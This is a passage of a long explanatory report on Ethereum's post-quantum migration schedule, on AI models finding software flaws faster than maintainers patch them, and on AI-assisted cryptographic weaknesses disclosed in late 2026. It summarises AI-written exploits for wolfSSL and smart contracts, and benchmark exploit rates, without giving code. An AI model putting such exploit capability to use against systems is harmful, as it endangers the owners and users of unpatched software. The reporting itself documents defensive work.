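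Validators are therefore easier to move than other users. The network can refuse to deal with validators that don't upgrade, as Chrome did with sites that missed its SHA-1 deadline, and those validators would lose their income. An owner who leaves ether in an old account faces no comparable pressure. The Ethereum Foundation expects moving accounts to take years longer than changing the protocol.

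### The strawmap

The Ethereum Foundation's *strawmap* is a public draft of Ethereum's future forks. It began as a discussion aid at a workshop in January 2026, and its name combines "strawman" and "roadmap". Five people maintain it, including Buterin. They describe it as one possible path and not a prediction, and they acknowledge that the Foundation's researchers disagree about the route. Forks after Hegotá have the placeholder names I\*, J\*, K\*, L\* and M\*.

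The February version had seven forks by 2029, about one every six months, and put the main quantum protection in M\*, in the second half of 2029. In July, Buterin published a new version after a meeting of researchers in Berlin. Four Pillars, a research firm that compared the two, found that the July version had six forks and moved full protection earlier, to L\*. The July version also named the new schemes for votes, payments and blob data, for which the February version had only general labels. Buterin said that a quantum-safe design for blobs had become urgent.

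On 19 August the maintainers added a fallback milestone, "minimum viable post-quantum", which would be complete at J\*, the third fork after Glamsterdam. By then validators could have registered their new keys, accounts could make payments with hash-based signatures, and blob data would have quantum-safe checks. Validators would also send a post-quantum "heartbeat", but their full votes would still use BLS signatures.

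The fallback is meant to keep the chain running through Q-day with weaker guarantees, and the Ethereum Foundation says researchers are still working out how much weaker. Its post identifies *finality* as one thing that would have to wait. Today a block becomes final once validators holding two thirds of the deposits vote for it. Reversing it would cost attackers at least a third of all deposits, because the network destroys the deposits of validators who vote for conflicting blocks. After Q-day a forger could sign conflicting votes in other validators' names, so those votes would no longer show whom to penalize.

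The researchers may also swap K\* and L\*, which would move the new votes one fork earlier and another large change one fork later. That change would let validators check a short proof instead of re-running every payment.

### The deadline of December 2029

The September post made the draft's last column a commitment. The Ethereum Foundation noted that Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft had also set targets for 2029. It called a Q-day in 2030 a deliberately aggressive assumption and said most credible estimates were later. Since nobody can schedule Q-day, the researchers wrote, "we have assigned ourselves a self-imposed deadline". They will not reconsider the deadline before January 2027, when they plan to review quantum progress with outside experts.

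This was a considerable change from early 2026, when the Foundation's post-quantum team cited engineering forecasts of the early to mid 2030s and argued that work had to start even if the machine was 8 to 12 years away. The two curves that Shaw fitted to the expert survey give a 6 to 17 percent chance that Q-day comes before December 2029.

The new priorities are, in order, keeping the network safe, the path to the J\* fallback, work on K\* and L\*, and the Foundation's other long-term projects. Those projects are faster finality, privacy, limits on the growth of stored data, and the short proofs that would replace re-running payments.

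Hegotá was the first test of that order. Unchained reports that researchers and nine client teams gave 397 grades to the 62 proposals for the fork. They rated two as essential, EIP-8141 and a rule that lets validators force a block to include payments that others are trying to censor. They declined 28, according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026). The censorship rule doesn't protect against quantum computers, so much of the work even on the fork that opens the way to quantum protection goes to something else. The Ethereum Foundation said it wanted almost no further changes to the validators' side unless they directly supported the quantum work, because the same people have to design I\* and J\*.

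### Whether five forks fit into three years

L\* is the fifth fork after Glamsterdam. If Glamsterdam activated in December 2026, developers would have 36 months for five forks, an average of 7.2 months each. The Ethereum Foundation calls this schedule "quite aggressive".

Ethereum's 18 forks from July 2016 to December 2025 came 6.6 months apart on average. That average overstates the pace of planned upgrades, because three of the forks only postponed the difficulty bomb, two were emergency measures during an attack, and two were steps of the same Merge. Counting only the planned upgrades since Byzantium in October 2017, and the Merge as one, leaves 11 forks about 9.8 months apart. The table applies both paces to the plan.

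| Milestone | Forks after Glamsterdam | Pace needed for December 2029 | Arrival at 9.8 months per fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback (J\*) | 3 | 12 months | Mid-2029 |
| Full protection, if K\* and L\* swap places | 4 | 9 months | Spring 2030 |
| Full protection (L\*) | 5 | 7.2 months | Early 2031 |

Ethereum has shipped five planned upgrades within 36 months only once, when London, the October 2021 rehearsal on the Beacon Chain, the Merge, the April 2023 withdrawal fork and Dencun all followed Berlin within 35 months. Developers had already been preparing the Merge for years, and the rehearsal took place on a chain that carried no ordinary payments. The new plan has a similar overlap, since the Ethereum Foundation wants work on I\* to mature while Hegotá ships, with research for J\* to L\* going on at the same time. The Foundation also says this will take more cryptographers, client developers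 and testers than any earlier series of forks, and the teams were already too stretched to deliver Pectra all at once.

The fallback is therefore realistic at the usual pace, but full protection by the deadline is unlikely unless the teams grow or work faster. The strawmap's maintainers note that their schedule assumes people do most of the development and that AI could shorten it considerably. On the survey curves, finishing in early 2031 instead of December 2029 raises the chance of being late from 6–17 percent to 8–22 percent. The accounts are the greater risk, because many would still be exposed in the mid-2030s if owners could not switch cheaply until J\* in 2029 and then took as long as Bitcoin's users took to adopt SegWit.

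The plan is already slipping. In April 2026, *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* scheduled Hegotá for the second half of 2026. By September the Foundation expected client teams to start building it only late in the year. Glamsterdam has not activated as of early December. *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk* (Brooks, 2026) reported on 25 November that testing on Hoodi, a public test network, was late and that the main network had no activation date. Developers normally give at least 30 days' notice, so a date chosen the next day would have been 26 December at the earliest. If Glamsterdam slips to the end of March 2027, the pace needed for L\* rises to one fork every 6.6 months.

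Glamsterdam also changes how Ethereum charges for computation, which could affect up to 15,000 existing contracts, according to Brooks. A similar side effect stopped the Constantinople upgrade 32 hours before it was due. This time the problem became public before anyone had set a date, which is an argument for letting the schedule slip.

### The proposal to put 2027 first

In November a group called Ethlabs proposed making defence against quantum computers and AI the network's main security priority for 2027. The proposal, *pqai27*, would protect accounts and validators' votes. According to EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026), Ethlabs argues that defences aimed only at quantum computers would address just part of the danger. AI could speed up the search for weaknesses in cryptography, and flaws in software are a separate risk.

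The possibility that an AI system could find a way to break elliptic curves on ordinary computers changes the case for a 2029 deadline. The Ethereum Foundation chose that date based on progress in quantum hardware, which outsiders can partly follow. An attack on ordinary computers would not need that hardware, and the first sign of it might be a theft. The planned hash-based signatures would also help against such an attack, since they do not use elliptic curves.

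Ethlabs wants the network's development plan to change accordingly. Ethereum has never kept a pace that would fit five forks into 2027, so trying to finish that year would mean combining the quantum work into fewer forks and postponing much of the rest. The most obvious projects to postpone are those the Foundation put last in September, such as privacy and faster finality. EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026) reports that Monnot presented the proposal as Ethlabs' own position and said that those involved had not agreed on its place among the priorities for 2027.

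The main objection to hurrying, which the Ethereum Foundation's researchers had already stated, is that a rushed move to immature cryptography can add more risk than it removes, because the new scheme may turn out to be weak or the software may contain errors. An error in leanVM could let somebody prove that validators had cast votes they never cast. The Foundation is spending $20 million on mathematical checks of such components. Ethlabs' argument therefore gives Ethereum a reason to replace elliptic curves sooner, if AI is getting better at breaking cryptography, and a reason to test the replacement for longer, if AI is also getting better at finding software flaws. Others think the existing plan is too slow. Four Pillars noted in July that some people objected even to a window of three to four years.

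### One hash function for everything

On 24 November the Foundation's researchers recommended Keccak-256 over four alternatives as the hash function for the new signatures and proofs, according to Danga (2026) in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*. The choice had been open all year. The announcement was part of a wider expansion of the Foundation's work against quantum and AI-assisted attacks.

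Every part of the design depends on the choice of hash function, so a weakness in it could let an attacker forge votes, payments and proofs. Until then the researchers' test versions had used Poseidon, a family of hash functions designed so that proofs about them take little computation. Poseidon is much younger than the standard hashes, and Coratger and colleagues wrote that recent attacks were forcing them to reconsider relying on its second version. They suggested that validators might have to register keys for two or three hash functions at once, so that the network could switch quickly if one failed.

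Ethereum uses Keccak-256 to derive account addresses, and NIST's SHA-3 standard is based on the same design. The Foundation wanted the most publicly studied function, with a safety margin so wide that "breaking the hash would require completely new cryptanalysis". Ethereum clients already include Keccak-256, so they would not need to add another hash function. The researchers rejected BLAKE3, the fastest of the well-known alternatives, because few people have tried to break it and it scrambles its input in only seven rounds.

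Keccak is slower to prove. On a machine with 16 virtual processors, leanVM can prove about 2.2 million BLAKE3 operations a second, compared with more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on the hardware the researchers used for their analysis. By a rough count, checking one XMSS signature takes about 170 hashes: 122 along the chains, 32 to link the key to the validator's public key, and a dozen or so to tie the chains together. At the Keccak rate, that is about 3,000 signatures a second before any other work the program has to do, so the 31,000 votes in a slot would take at least ten seconds on one machine. The aggregators would still have to split the work, but Keccak doesn't make the plan impractical.

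Client teams still have to adopt the recommendation on their calls before it becomes a rule of the network. The Foundation has not adopted 2027 as a finishing date. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reported that the Foundation's research would continue beyond 2027. The January 2027 review will be the first scheduled opportunity to move the deadline.

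## AI finds software flaws faster than they are repaired, 2025 to November 2026

AI was already finding software flaws when Ethlabs raised that concern in its call for defences against AI. In the year to 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By then Anthropic knew of 629 that the programs' maintainers had repaired.

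A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or take over a server. An *exploit* is code that uses the vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change to the program that removes it. The maintainers of open-source programs are often volunteers.

### What the models could do by 2026

The best score on CyberGym, an academic test of how well models find software flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Such tests use known flaws, so finding new ones in working software is better evidence of this ability.

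Much of that evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and did not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, lists results from outside testers. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but 271 is a large number for a browser that experts had been checking for two decades.

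The model also wrote an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. The exploit would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The error was in the program's checks, not in the mathematics of cryptography. AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics later in the year. Anthropic's public list of findings also includes a medium-severity flaw in the ML-DSA code of another encryption library, libgcrypt, so software that implements NIST's new signatures needs repairs too.

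### Tests on smart contracts

Developers often cannot change a smart contract after release, so a flaw may be permanent. In December 2025, researchers in an Anthropic-backed programme published *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, which tested ten AI models on simulated copies of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together the models produced working exploits for 207 contracts (51 percent) and took $550 million in simulated money.

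The models' training data might have included reports of some of those thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after 1 March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 successfully attacked 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million.

They also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw. The models found two new flaws worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218. Few attackers would bother for that, but the profit grows as models get cheaper or better. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a similar test, EVMbench, built from 120 flaws that auditors had found. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72 percent at exploiting them, compared with 32 percent for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

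These models all predate Mythos Preview, so the results probably understate what an attacker with a late-2026 model could do. Contract authors can run the same models before release, when flaws are still easy to repair. Owners of money in an old contract can only withdraw it, since Ethereum's community has a policy against using forks to recover lost funds.

### A head start for selected defenders

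Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The programme's main page, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

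On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and maintainers would probably need such tools, compared with the 200 or so that had them.

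According to an October analysis on Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company restored them on 1 July. Fable 5, the version for the general public, refused cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders.

Anthropic widened access again on 21 August, this time to the model's results. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run Mythos 5 in the background. A company's security team can scan its own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but it cannot ask the model to write an exploit. This is a sensible way to help a hospital or a small utility without helping attackers, although it only works if users cannot manipulate the tool into doing something else. Anthropic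 also offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source projects.

The head start helped companies that own the software they scan the most. In the first month, the original partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into its next release. Anthropic has not said how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired.

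The lead over other AI companies was also short. In August, four months after Glasswing began, an outside review by AI companies warned of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites. OpenAI's technology had helped find the flaws, and OpenAI reported them, but other companies or governments with such a model might not.

### How many flaws got fixed

Outsiders can see only the open-source part of Glasswing, whose findings Anthropic lists in a public ledger. In the 2 November ledger, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

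The count of 217 fixed flaws is too low, because it includes only those whose ledger entry has the status "fixed". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site on AI, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. The difference matters most for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 15 new fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger closely. Both companies have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models.

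Even by the more favorable figures, repairs lagged far behind discoveries. The table takes the dashboard's first counts from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and Anthropic's May report, and the November counts from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
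| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 126 |

At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports they already had. That estimate is too pessimistic because some reports are wrong or trivial and patches always lag behind reports. But the backlog tripled in under six months. The increase in reports would have been larger if Anthropic had not removed many duplicates from the November total (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

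VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because a successful programme, in which defenders repair flaws before attackers learn of them, would also produce a low number.

### What the wider counts leave out

The number of new vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic, which cites VulnCheck. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited held steady at about 1.4 percent. If it stays there, attackers will exploit about 1,400 of those 100,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 from 2025.

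Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to the journalist Brian Krebs of Krebs on Security. The company owns that code and can change it without anyone else's approval.

These totals depend on how much people search for and report flaws, so they cannot show whether software is getting safer or how many flaws remain. The number recorded in a year might double because programs got worse or because people searched them more, and more searching was the main reason in 2026. The totals also omit many repairs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Java library vulnerabilities*, reports that IBM and Red Hat fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries without saying which libraries or how serious the flaws were.

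Severity ratings are also uncertain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. That gap is a reason for caution about the figure of "10,000 serious flaws", although the partners who found those flaws were often rating their own code.

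### Where repair stalls

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone confirms it, writes a patch and releases it, and the owner of each affected machine installs the patch. AI has made flaws easier to find, which has created a backlog in confirming and patching them and in installing the patches.

Models produce false alarms, so a person has to reproduce each flaw and check that it matters. By November, six outside firms hired by Anthropic had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, or 17 percent. They judged 94 percent of those real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the checked findings to maintainers, and says it is holding back many confirmed ones for lack of staff. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

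In October Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a service that sends reports, unchecked by a human, to projects that volunteer for them. This removes Anthropic's own bottleneck by leaving the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* advises projects to join only if they can already keep up with verified reports, and acknowledges that many are overwhelmed.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program built into a huge number of devices. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, he and his colleagues had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine to assess. They had therefore rejected 76 percent of the reports they had assessed, compared with the 6 percent rejection rate that the outside firms found. The 25 assessed reports are a small sample, and curl may have few serious flaws left because its code has had unusually close scrutiny, but a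 volunteer still had to read every report. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public because of what its maintainers call an avalanche of reports.

KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, checks each finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it. By its own count, it has sent 120 reports to 15 projects, about eight each, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent. This method would be far too slow for 38,000 findings.

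In the programme's early months, serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. Companies patched their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. The tool used a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview, so patching speed seems to depend more on who owns the code than on how good the model is.

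PHP is the clearest case of a patch that stalled. An outside security audit found one of its two critical flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation for the delay. Some repairs would have broken existing websites, some might have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others needed changes to many add-ons by other authors, which "seemed impossible to coordinate". The security team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice. Because nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, work stopped and restarted for months. Bitcoin's developers spent years on similar arguments, although they knew exactly what the danger was.

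Releasing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which is why Bitcoin's developers hid the worst part of the 2018 bug and Geth's team delays explaining its fixes. By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. AI makes the weeks after a patch more dangerous. In November, Google reported that criminals were using language models to work out from a patch which flaw it repairs (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press).

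*5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the PHP team had planned to announce its flaws and fixes together, but details leaked first. The team rushed out the patches on 21 October. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported that nearly 70 percent of websites needed them. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took sites offline that day.

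Anthropic's figure of 629 patched flaws counts patches that maintainers released, and the company notes that system owners may not have installed them widely. Owners of systems running PHP had a few days to install its patches. Early reports of attacks were premature, and two security firms withdrew claims that attackers had succeeded. By Sunday 25 October, several experts had worked out how to exploit the flaws. The next day CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed them as exploited and ordered federal civilian agencies to patch by Thursday, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). CISA's list includes failed attempts, but *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported on 27 October that some attacks had worked.

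So owners who patched at once were safe, but waiting a week was risky. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the credit-rating firm Moody's, owners typically take three months to patch even exploited vulnerabilities.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Owners delay patching partly because a patch can break things. On 17 November an internal network that the NSA uses for classified information went down. The agency said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after the PHP alert some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" from patching as expected. The two accounts could both be true, since agencies often install patches during scheduled maintenance, but only Clayton linked the outage to the rush to patch.

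Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had failures the same week, and the FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The evidence does not support blaming all of these failures on AI and patching. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attacker caused them. However, Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that work on the PHP flaws led to limited outages and delays.

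An outage of a few hours from a failed update is usually a smaller loss than a break-in, so it makes sense to patch a website quickly, since its owner can restore it from a backup. The case for speed is less clear for a machine that controls a pump or a ventilator, because a failed update can itself cause harm and the owner may have no spare machine to test it on.

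## AI finds weaknesses in cryptography, November and December 2026

A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method weakens every program that uses the method, even a correctly written one. Patching the program cannot fix the flaw, so owners have to replace the method. Within three days the public learned of two sets of such weaknesses that AI models had helped to find, and much of the discussion treated them as one. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on the lattice problems behind NIST's new standards, but the attack was not practical. On 2 December US agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The details remain secret.

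### Earlier results, July to October

The first signs had come on 28 July 2026, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. It describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, whose designers withdrew it from NIST's signature contest the next day. The other was a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither affected any system in use.

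On 5 October Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced and they had simplified and strengthened. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and theorists had assumed that no method could be substantially faster. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps, which saves about 1 percent on a list of a million numbers, before overhead.

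The saving has no practical use, and common encryption methods do not depend on 3SUM. But people believe the assumptions behind those methods mainly because experts have failed to disprove them, which was also the main reason people believed the 3SUM assumption before an AI model disproved it.

### The lattice result of 30 November

On 16 November Anthropic sent a collection of lattice results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group's 21 academic and industry cryptographers advise on how to disclose a break. Anthropic published the results two weeks later with the group's verdict.

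ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main standards for key exchange and signatures, rely on large tables of numbers. To keep keys small and the arithmetic fast, their designers built the tables from blocks in which one row of 256 numbers determines the rest. Cryptographers call a lattice made this way *structured*. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected.

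An attack can have this property and still be useless against real keys. Suppose that the best earlier attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). Both formulas are invented and simpler than the real ones.

| Size of the problem (n) | Earlier attack, steps | New attack, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^729 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1,000 |
| 8,192 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,197 |
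| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,744 |

The new attack takes less work than the earlier one only when the size n is somewhat above 8,192, while ML-KEM uses sizes between 512 and 1,024. At those sizes the earlier attack takes far less work than the new one, and even it is infeasible. The new attack does mean that making keys very large adds less security. Doubling n from 8,192 to 16,384 multiplies the work of the earlier attack by 2^2,048, but that of the new one by only 2^547.

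CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reaches the same judgement about the real algorithm. According to the group, breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, on a scale it calls "galactic", and would also need a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind them.

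The group had some stake in the outcome, because one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both methods that became NIST's standards. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concluded that the result does not break the standards. Tommaso Gagliardoni, a cryptographer who had followed two weeks of rumours about a catastrophic discovery, called the result a "nothingburger".

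However, CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed at the sizes people use. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Like the attacks on Rainbow and SIKE, this attack exploits something that designers had added to make a method practical.

CIRG advised everyone to keep migrating, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids of methods based on different kinds of mathematics. It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, even less efficient ones. HQC is the only key-exchange method not based on lattices that NIST has chosen so far, and its standard is not due until about 2027.

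### What the agencies and the companies confirmed

On 2 December, the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately.

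Apple, Amazon, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Oracle, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the advice late that night, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reactions. UK cybersecurity officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and said there was no immediate threat.

On the evening of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results that Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) pointed out that NIST seemed to be writing only about the published lattice work. The statement named no algorithm and did not mention the private disclosures, so a reader could not tell whether those affected the new standards too.

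On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

They did not identify the affected standards. Johnson (2026) observed in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that they also did not explain whether the discoveries only weaken an assumption or defeat a method completely. The agencies ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, and the companies ruled out only an immediate threat to the public. Both statements are consistent with an attack so expensive that only a rich government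 could use it, against a few chosen targets.

### What outsiders infer

The best-known attempt to identify the weakness came within hours. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

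Valsorda first noted that a better quantum algorithm would not threaten anyone now without a large quantum computer, and that the agencies had mentioned no progress in building one. He then looked at the algorithms the NSA wanted operators to find in their systems. The list includes every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, so it covers P-256, the 256-bit curve that much of the internet uses. It includes pairing-based cryptography, most of which also uses groups of about 256 bits, but leaves out RSA. For root certificates that owners cannot yet move to the new methods, the NSA accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 as a stopgap.

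The NSA had previously opposed hybrids, but its advice now allowed them, including the common combination of ML-KEM with the 256-bit curve X25519. Valsorda took this as another sign that the agency wanted people to use whatever they could install fastest.

The NSA could have written the same list even if nobody had found anything wrong with 256-bit curves. The Linux developer Matthew Garrett points out in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so a missing algorithm is not necessarily insecure. His example is Ed25519, a signature method that is missing from the list although the similar NIST curves are on it. *Feds*, a news report by Matishak and Martin (2026), adds that the NSA had not approved any of the listed algorithms for national security systems before. The agency's new tolerance of hybrids is better evidence of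 haste, but it does not show which algorithm caused the hurry.

Other claims came from people who may have had private information. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he later retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The security writer Bruce Schneier had a source who said P-256 was broken, though Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

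Breaking P-256 is supposed to take about 2^128 steps, and a cryptographer would call it broken if any attack took substantially fewer. The attack on Rainbow needed about 2^61 basic operations and took a laptop a weekend. At the same speed, an attack of 2^80 operations would take about half a million laptops a weekend, which a government or a large company could afford. An attack of 2^100 would need more than 500 billion laptops. Schneier's source could have been right about an attack of either size.

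A larger curve also has a larger security margin. If a new attack cut the exponent by a quarter, breaking P-256 would take 2^96 steps instead of 2^128, and breaking P-384 would take 2^144 instead of 2^192. The NSA could therefore sensibly recommend P-384 for a while even if the weakness affected every elliptic curve.

| Claim | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A quantum algorithm weakens structured lattices in theory | Anthropic | Published, and CIRG reviewed it |
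| AI models found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI | Official statements without details |
| Those weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Anthropic and OpenAI | Official statement without details |
| Ordinary computers can attack 256-bit elliptic curves much faster than expected | Valsorda | Inference from the NSA's advice |
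| P-256 is "broken" in the cryptographers' sense | Schneier's unnamed source | Rumour |
| RSA may be affected as well | Prince | A post that Prince later softened |

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. According to Soghoian, Joyce called the migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. That assessment fits everything officials have confirmed. Even Valsorda, who wants much faster action, told ordinary people there was no reason to panic.

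### Schedules move forward

Anthropic and OpenAI moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and said they would finish critical systems sooner. Because both companies know what the weaknesses are, the new schedule is the strongest public evidence that they consider the weaknesses serious. It is not conclusive, because they had just told everyone else to hurry and would have looked careless if they had kept their old dates.

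The warning also prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google already had an unusually early target of 2029. Because the two companies make Chrome and Firefox, they can press websites to follow, as Google did with Chrome over SHA-1.

On 21 October, NIST settled its timeline by approving the final version of its transition report, by Moody and colleagues. On 3 December it told organisations to accelerate their migration, called for a reassessment of how long the vulnerable methods will remain adequate, and promised to release a more aggressive timeline soon.

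The new timeline may have to change the order in which algorithms are retired, as well as the dates. The 2024 draft kept full approval for 256-bit elliptic curves five years longer than for RSA-2048, but if Valsorda is right, the curves should be retired first.

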